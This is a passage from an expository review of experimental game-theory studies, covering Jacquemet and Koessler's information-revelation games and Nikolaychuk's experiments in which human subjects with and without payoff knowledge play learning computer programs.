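This raised the possibility that in longer games the informed player would be better off not knowing the payoff table. Jacquemet and Koessler tested this by running the same game with 23 pairs in which neither player knew the table. Subjects in the informed player's role averaged between 2.10 and 2.85, depending on the length of the game. Subjects who did know the table earned more at every length.

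Opponents helped the informed players by reading the record of earlier rounds imperfectly. An opponent won the next round 78% of the time when the informed player had used his information in at least half of the earlier rounds of a game, but only 40% of the time when he had mostly played the other action. She could have won at least half of these rounds by tossing a coin, so the record had misled her. However, an informed player earns nothing in a round where he plays the wrong action to mislead her, so these figures don't show that he should have bluffed more often.

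In a second version, the informed player should in theory reveal everything, and he used his information in 94% to 100% of cases. His opponent could then have been certain which table was in use, but she chose the right reply only about nine times in ten.

A third version rewards partial revelation. The informed player should use his information three-quarters of the time until the last round, and in games of three or more rounds the subjects did so between 66% and 89% of the time. This is only weak support for the theory, because the rates in the hiding game covered much the same range, from 58% to 89%. Someone who used his information about three-quarters of the time in every game would look nearly optimal in this version and careless in the hiding game. The subjects didn't follow quite so fixed a rule, since the length of the game affected how much they hid in the first version but not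 in the third.

The evidence on payoffs is also less exact than the averages suggest. In the four-round hiding game, the informed players' average has a margin of error of nearly 0.6, while the whole value of their information is about 0.7 in theory. In the 2011 paper, Jacquemet and Koessler say that the value of information matches the prediction in most instances. In the version published in 2013, they write that it "does not always coincide with the theoretical prediction" but changes with the length of the game as the theory predicts.

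The uninformed player also had a source of information that the theory leaves out. She played the same opponent 20 times and learnt the true table after each game, so she could find out how often that opponent bluffed.

### What knowledge earns

In a zero-sum game, an informed player can gain only at the other's expense. Nikolaychuk (2012), in *Does it Pay to Know More in Games of Incomplete Information?*, studied games in which the players' interests partly agree. Each of the 124 subjects played three two-by-two games for 50 rounds against a computer program.

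The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. The second was a stag hunt, in which both players get 2 if they cooperate, a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 1 whatever the other player does. The third was a battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each player gets 3 from coordinating on their preferred outcome and 2 from coordinating on the other.

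Informed subjects saw both players' payoffs. Uninformed subjects knew only that every payoff was 0, 1, 2 or 3 and would stay the same throughout a game. All of them saw their own payoff after each round but never the other side's action, which made the task harder than learning through interaction alone.

In the baseline, an uninformed subject faced an uninformed program that repeated actions that had earned high payoffs. The table shows how average payoffs per round changed when Nikolaychuk informed either the subject or the program. In the last two columns, the program knew the payoffs and had a model of how the subject learns. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

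| Game | Informed subject: change for subject | Informed subject: change for program | Informed program: change for subject | Informed program: change for program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +0.03 (n.s.) | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Stag hunt | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) |
| Battle of the sexes | +0.24 | +0.03 (n.s.) | −0.82 | +0.03 (n.s.) |

Knowing the payoffs did not help subjects in the prisoner's dilemma. They defected more often, the program soon did the same, and only the program ended up worse off. In the other two games, subjects who knew the payoffs kept choosing one action until the program followed, which resembles Schipper's strategic teaching. This led the program to the outcome the subjects preferred in the battle of the sexes, and to cooperation in the stag hunt, where the program gained slightly more than the subjects did.

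Nikolaychuk concludes that a purposeful opponent can easily exploit uninformed people. His figures show that such an opponent can hurt them, especially in the battle of the sexes, where they lost 0.82 a round. But the program that caused this loss earned no more than the uninformed program had. The pair's combined payoff fell by almost as much as the subject's, so most of the money was lost to poor coordination. By contrast, a leader who exploits a learner in Deng and colleagues' sense ends up with more for herself.

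Playing against an informed opponent did not always hurt uninformed subjects. Another program had access to its own payoffs and factored in what the actions it did not choose would have earned, but it had no model of the subject. Uninformed subjects did slightly better against this program than in the baseline in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and about equally well in the battle of the sexes.

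Nikolaychuk simulated simple strategies against the programs the subjects had played, and found that many subjects would have earned more by using one. Informed subjects earned less than a player who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma or always cooperated in the stag hunt. Uninformed subjects generally earned less than a program that repeated what had paid well, and sometimes less than one that chose at random. But subjects did well in the battle of the sexes when the opponent had no model of them, perhaps because they experimented more in the early rounds and found an outcome they liked before the program had settled on one.

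These results may be due more to subjects not knowing the game than to their competing with a program. Nikolaychuk contrasts them with an earlier experiment by Duersch and colleagues, in which subjects who knew the payoffs consistently earned more than the learning programs they faced. His subjects had to discover their own payoffs without seeing what the other side did, so they had little chance of learning its preferences.
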